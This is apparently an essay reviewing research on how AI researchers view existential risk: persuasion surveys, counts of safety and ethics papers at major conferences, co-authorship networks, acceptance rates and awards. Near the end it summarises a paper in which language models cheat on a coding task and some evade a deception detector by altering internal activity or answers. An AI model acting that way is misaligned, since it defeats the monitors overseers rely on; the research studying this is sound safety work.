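Progress in AI does not seem to have raised researchers' estimates of the danger. In surveys by AI Impacts, researchers expected human-level AI considerably sooner in 2023 than in 2016, but the median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome was the same. Those surveys predate the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026, so researchers may answer differently now.

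### A reading that changed few minds

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading a short excerpt. The survey software randomly chose one of four excerpts for each person:

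- Stuart Russell's essay on misaligned goals, which was also in the pilot;
- Bill Joy's warning about the dangers of several new technologies;
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison.

Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but no excerpt had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. On average, participants became slightly more concerned, and the dramatic account had about as much effect as the news article. Field suggests that experts hold one of two stable views of AI, either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may be unable to control.

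The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each excerpt. With groups that small, Field had a good chance of detecting a one-point difference on the five-point scale, but would probably have missed a half-point difference. The reading also took less than five minutes, and the excerpts differed in author and claim as well as tone, as they had in the pilot.

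Field found that about 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence (Bostrom's thesis about useful subgoals) or knew only the name. Those who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field thinks that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it is equally possible that people who are already worried learn the vocabulary. Field also recruited safety researchers through the fellowship that funded the study, and they knew these terms and were much more concerned than the rest. Including them would produce some correlation even if learning a term persuades nobody.

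An event at Harvard in March 2026 had more visible effects on a different audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after. The respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

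People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This is consistent with the results from Field's experts and suggests that an argument may have the most effect on people who haven't heard it before.

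However, the survey is weak evidence about machine-learning researchers. Only eight of the 89 were academics or faculty researchers in any subject, and most of the audience was already very worried. There was no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt pressure to agree with him. Forty people answered the survey before the event but not after it, and they may have been less impressed. The results do show that some newcomers who choose to hear a blunt argument about extinction will accept it.

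### How to test framing by itself

None of these studies kept the claim the same while changing how it was presented. Reviewers' ratings of position papers can't isolate the effect of presentation either, because every paper made a different argument. A proper test would start with a single claim, such as that developers cannot yet tell whether an advanced model is hiding its goals, and that deploying such a model could cause people to permanently lose control of it.

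The experimenters would write two versions of equal length, with the same evidence and the same author. One might open with the simulated claw that only appeared to hold a ball and present the problem as a fault in training. The other might open with the loss of human control. Both would include the same sentence stating the full claim. After reading, participants would say in their own words what the author thought could happen. If those who read the engineering version didn't mention the loss of control, the wording would have obscured the claim, and their agreement would mean no more than agreement with Steinhardt's posts.

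The invitation should not mention safety, and a computer should assign the versions at random. A third group would read something unrelated, to show how much people's answers change without any argument. The experimenters could vary the author's name or the type of evidence in further groups, to separate the effects of status and content from those of wording. They would ask people how much they liked the text right after they read it, and measure their beliefs again several months later, when they would have less reason to please anyone.

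The main outcome should be what researchers do over the next year or two. The experimenters could collect participants' papers, grant applications and workshop submissions. Judges who do not know which version each person read could then decide whether the research had changed. They would need to distinguish new projects from old ones with "safety" added to the title, a relabelling that Hobbhahn had noticed. Public records would also cover participants who ignore a follow-up email.

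Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the pilot. In Gates's interviews, 15% of those who replied reported doing something new after a conversation of up to an hour, and a short text would probably achieve less. If 5% of readers changed their work after one version and 10% after the other, the experimenters would need about 430 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more people for the third group. At the response rate AI Impacts achieved, the two main groups would require about 5,700 invitations. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers in 2023 and offered respondents $50 each, so a study of this size is feasible. Payments to the two main groups would total about $43,000, not including the work of following participants for a year or more.

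## Which concerns the proceedings accepted

Unlike surveys of what researchers say about AI risk, conference proceedings record the work they spent months on and got past reviewers. *Whose Safety?*, which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro in November 2026, gives a detailed count of such papers. It covers 69,290 papers, almost every main-track paper at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025.

### Sorting the papers

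Four of the conferences cover AI in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

- Safety: aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe.
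- Ethics: harm to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy.
- Reliability: robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrower systems, such as image classifiers.
- General machine learning: everything else.

The model classified borderline papers as safety or ethics. Another DeepSeek model then reread the 3,172 possible safety papers and 5,202 possible ethics papers, and removed those that treated the concern as a side issue. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

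| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Safety papers increased 38-fold while the conferences nearly tripled in size. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so safety papers narrowly overtook them in 2025.

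To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from a different family, label samples of the papers. The two models agreed closely on which papers to keep at the first stage (a kappa of 0.89) but only moderately on which to remove at the second (0.46). One author then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with DeepSeek on 73% of them. This review did not cover mistakes that both models made. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but labelling errors could hardly produce a 38-fold rise, and the papers kept at the first stage show the same trend.

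The counts also show that ethics research was only partly separate. Fairness researchers had their own conference from 2018, yet about two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the AI and language conferences. But those conferences took a narrower range of work. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML were about privacy, while FAccT and AIES published more on governance, accountability and public participation.

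### What the safety papers study

DeepSeek's model also assigned each paper one main subject. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training (training a model to behave as people intend) accounted for 72% of the safety papers.

| Main subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
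| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% |

The last four rows total 28 papers, or 1.3%. They cover much of what safety researchers emphasise in public, such as models that deceive their developers or help someone make a weapon. Control research, for example, is about how to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

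The 1.3% probably understates how much such work exists. A paper that uses interpretability to detect deception may count only as interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for dangerous capabilities might appear. Much of the research on catastrophic risk takes place in companies and small organisations that often skip conferences. Still, the figure shows that very little such work reached the main tracks as a paper's main subject.

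The interpretability figure could be too high for a different reason. Under the study's rules, research that yields general insight into how models reason counts as safety research, even if it uses a toy model. Language-processing specialists did such research for years without any thought of catastrophe. The second stage should have removed papers with no safety purpose, but the two models agreed least at that stage. Of all the safety papers, 37% described no harm in their abstracts.

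About 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers studied people, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audited a system. For ethics papers, the figures were roughly 10%, 5% and 5%.

Safety researchers may have adopted the habits of the conferences where they publish, rather than having an unusually narrow idea of evidence. Of the safety papers, 97% came from conferences that mostly reward measurements, while a third of the ethics papers came from ethics conferences, which welcome interviews and audits. Ordinary machine-learning papers at the same conferences as the safety papers would be a fairer comparison, and Birhane and colleagues identified quantitative evidence as a value in 85% of the famous ones.

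### Whose harm counts as a safety problem?

Silva and Oduro counted the papers to test an argument about race. They start from the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as the model for all humanity. In her account, Europeans defined this model by contrast with Black and Indigenous people and used the contrast to justify slavery and colonialism.

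Silva and Oduro argue that a definition of AI safety can repeat this exclusion, because it determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Anti-Blackness has already had catastrophic results, so they reject the idea that it is a lesser problem affecting only part of humanity. They also point to the safety policies of leading AI companies, most of which require action if a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape control, but not if it systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or employment. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

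The researchers said in advance what evidence would count against their argument, such as safety papers describing racial harm in safety terms. They found very little such evidence. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as a feature of a dataset, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers in either class that focused on race, three described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers.

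Some of this follows from the definitions. The study normally classed work on social bias in language models as ethics, so it was likely from the start to find few safety papers about race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely more on the abstracts' vocabulary and on where the papers appeared. Similarly, only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But such harm defined the ethics class, and a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count.

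The most persuasive evidence concerns harm caused by safety measures. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align a model, harmed speakers of African American English. These papers presented this as an ethical problem, but anyone building a safety filter also needs to know whose speech it wrongly blocks.

Counting abstracts cannot show why the division exists. Silva and Oduro trace it partly to the safety movement's intellectual roots, which they connect to eugenics, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Authors may also write about "bias" because reviewers at FAccT expect that word, just as safety authors write about "jailbreaks" for reviewers at ICLR. Even if the division is only habit, companies that consult only the safety literature will miss most of the evidence about racial harm.

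### Is a sturdier image classifier a safety result?

*Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, used a much broader definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each matching paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers. The safety terms included "AI robustness", and the instructions to Gemini described safety as making advanced systems robust and reliable.

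Roytburg and Miller would class a paper on training image classifiers to resist adversarial examples as safety, while Silva and Oduro would class it as reliability. Both pairs would class a paper on defending chatbots against malicious prompts as safety. Silva and Oduro compared the labels directly, using 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections. They agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as ethics, but on only 27% of those labelled as safety, and had classed another 31% of the safety papers as reliability.

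Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a broad definition of AI safety. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and found 383 papers whose authors gave safety as a motive. They sorted these by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which are errors and unusual cases in data that can mislead a model. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour and included papers on machines that tamper with their own rewards, as well as the few papers on superintelligence. The influential papers they list include the paper on sanity checks for saliency maps and the InstructGPT paper.

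They conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. In their view, treating it as a project about human extinction drives away researchers who doubt that danger, misleads the public and creates resistance to useful precautions. They still want research on existential risk to continue.

Their method helped produce this breadth. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so they were bound to find many papers about noisy data. They also left out the online forums where much of the writing on existential risk appears. But their point about motives is still sound, because they excluded papers that gave no clear safety reason for the work.

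The right definition depends on the question. A narrow one is better for tracking worries about misaligned or dangerous AI in the proceedings, and by that measure they were almost absent in 2020. For warnings about harm in general, it makes more sense to combine Silva and Oduro's safety and ethics papers, whose total share rose from 5.1% in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, a much less dramatic change than under the narrow definition.

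### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller also mapped co-authorship. They labelled each author by the search terms in their papers and kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than those for safety and ethics because a collaboration between the two communities counts once in the overall total but against each community separately. If there were 100 collaborations within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them, 177 of 213 (83%) would be within a community, but the figure would be 100 of 136 (74%) for safety and 77 of 113 (68%) for ethics. The reported percentages match this calculation almost exactly, but it leaves out authors who work on both subjects, and 51% of the authors in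 the network had used terms from both lists. Some of them may have used only a stray word such as "transparency", but the 83.1% seems to describe the specialists and not the whole network.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the number of steps between people in the network, where each step joins two people who have written a paper together. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected. When they kept the network the same but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among its members 1,000 times, 21.5% of such pairs were connected. The real communities are therefore further apart than random groups of the same size would be.

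The gap is fairly modest, though. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so an ethics researcher was slightly less likely to be linked to another ethics researcher than to a safety researcher. Within seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for pairs from the same community was no longer statistically significant.

Roytburg and Miller put more emphasis on how few people connect the communities. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics, but they were also on 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. In almost any network of co-authors, a few people with many collaborators lie on most of the routes, however the authors are labelled. Only about five percentage points of the 58.0% are related to the division between safety and ethics. Removing the 100 best-connected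 authors reduced the figure to zero in both the real network and the shuffled ones, so this is weak evidence that contact between the communities is especially fragile.

The abstract of *Mind the Gap!* attributes more than 85% of the connections between the communities to 5% of papers. In the corresponding table, which counts authors rather than papers, the top 5% account for 88.1% of the connections, compared with 86.4% under shuffled labels.

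### Why did safety papers multiply after 2023?

The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Researchers wrote most of the papers for the 2023 conferences before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or within six months after it. The 2024 conferences were the first for which most authors could plan a project knowing that millions of people were using a chatbot.

The subjects that grew support this explanation. Papers on attacking, defending, testing and restricting models rose from about 6 in 2020 to about 770 in 2025, roughly 60% of the whole increase. Over the same period, papers on agent foundations, the abstract theory of goal-directed systems, rose only from 6 to about 8. If arguments about superintelligence had caused the rise, one might expect more theory and more than the 28 papers on scheming, control and similar subjects. However, a researcher convinced by those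 arguments might still choose a problem that is easier to measure, as *Concrete Problems* had recommended.

Silva and Oduro's definition of safety may also have inflated the rise, because they count robustness as safety for language models but not for image classifiers. A researcher who defended image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would therefore become a safety researcher in the data, even if their views had not changed. Adding the safety and reliability papers together for each year would show how often this happened.

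Silva and Oduro cite accounts that date safety's rise as an institution to 2023, and more funding and public attention that year would also have produced more papers. The counts don't show how much each cause contributed. But deployed language models gave researchers something to attack and repair, and anyone who credits better arguments for the increase has to explain why so few of the new papers are about the dangers those arguments describe.

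### Acceptance rates by subject

Judging how reviewers received safety papers requires knowing how many they rejected as well as how many they accepted. Suppose, hypothetically, that authors submitted 640 safety papers in 2023 and 2,320 in 2024. Reviewers would have accepted a quarter of them in both years, and all the growth would have come from more submissions. If authors had instead submitted 400 and then 3,000, reviewers would have become much harsher, accepting 19% instead of 40%, while the number of published papers still more than tripled. Growth at conferences often comes from submissions. ICLR (2025) accepted 1,444 more papers than the year before, although its acceptance rate rose only from 31% to 32%.

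The best data on rejections come from ICLR. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 papers submitted there between 2021 and 2026. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%, but rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition tasks to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

Xu and colleagues do not discuss an acceptance rate for safety as a whole. A subject label for societal questions and fairness, which authors could choose only in 2024, had one of the lowest rates relative to the rest, but the researchers warn that the label may have been ambiguous. The acceptance rate for work on reducing hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, was 28.7% in 2026, almost exactly the average.

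Differences in quality could explain some of these gaps, so Xu and colleagues also compared papers with the same average reviewer score. At a score of about 5, ICLR accepted 52.6% of papers in the five most successful of the 55 topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. In 2026 the typical gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points between groups of 75 papers with a 30% acceptance rate. A paper's topic seems to matter beyond its score, but probably not much in most cases.

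Even a clear difference would not prove bias, because reviewers in one field may give higher scores than those in another for work of the same quality, and an area chair may know something the score doesn't reflect.

Ten fast-growing topics, most of them about language models, had an average acceptance rate of 32.5% in 2026, compared with 24.6% for ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking, though the two groups had nearly the same median scores. Safety research on language models may therefore have benefited from being new, whatever reviewers thought of its warnings. Xu and colleagues also searched titles for 139 promotional words, such as "novel" and "breakthrough", and found no relationship between their use in a topic's titles and the topic's acceptance rate. This is a crude test of framing, but it counts against the idea that promotional language helps papers get accepted.

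Researchers could test directly for bias against safety papers at ICLR, which makes rejected submissions public. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) identifies 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025, 4,922 accepted and 5,494 rejected, with scores close to the point where acceptance becomes more likely than rejection. Researchers could sort these papers by subject, as Silva and Oduro did, and compare safety papers with others that had the same score. The same test would not work with public data from NeurIPS, because for 2024 Xu and colleagues could find reviews of about 4,562 accepted papers but only 268 rejected ones.

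### Awards in 2025 and 2026

Awards show what a few senior researchers admire, but they are too few to reveal much about a whole field. NeurIPS (2025) honoured seven papers. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) lists three, on the theory of a common network design, a method for training networks, and the way language models get lost in long conversations. The last exposes a weakness in deployed systems, but none of the three is mainly about safety in Silva and Oduro's sense.

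ICML gave seven awards in its main track in 2026, and one honourable mention went to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper about lie detectors for language models. The researchers trained models on a coding task where models tend to cheat, and penalised a model whenever a detector reading its internal activity judged it deceptive. Some models deceived openly, some changed their internal activity so that the detector missed the deception, and others changed their answers to get past it. A strong penalty helped prevent these outcomes when the researchers also discouraged the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

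In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) honoured the paper and praised its combination of experiments and proofs, but called its language about honesty and deception "somewhat anthropomorphic". This is a rare public record of judges objecting to how a safety paper was framed.

ICLR and ICML honoured ten main-track papers that year, one of them on safety. That is about what one would expect if safety papers made up 6.4% of the candidates, though zero would also have been unsurprising. ICML also made sure that its candidates came from all eight of its subject areas, to allow for different standards between them, so its awards do not simply reflect which papers scored highest.

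By 2026, alignment was well enough established at ICML for a paper warning about alignment research to win the main award for position papers. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, argues that authorities can suppress speech with the methods developed to align AI. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that it challenged researchers who assume they are a force for good. The other award for position papers that year, an honourable mention, went to a paper arguing that research on deepfakes neglects the victims of fake sexual images.
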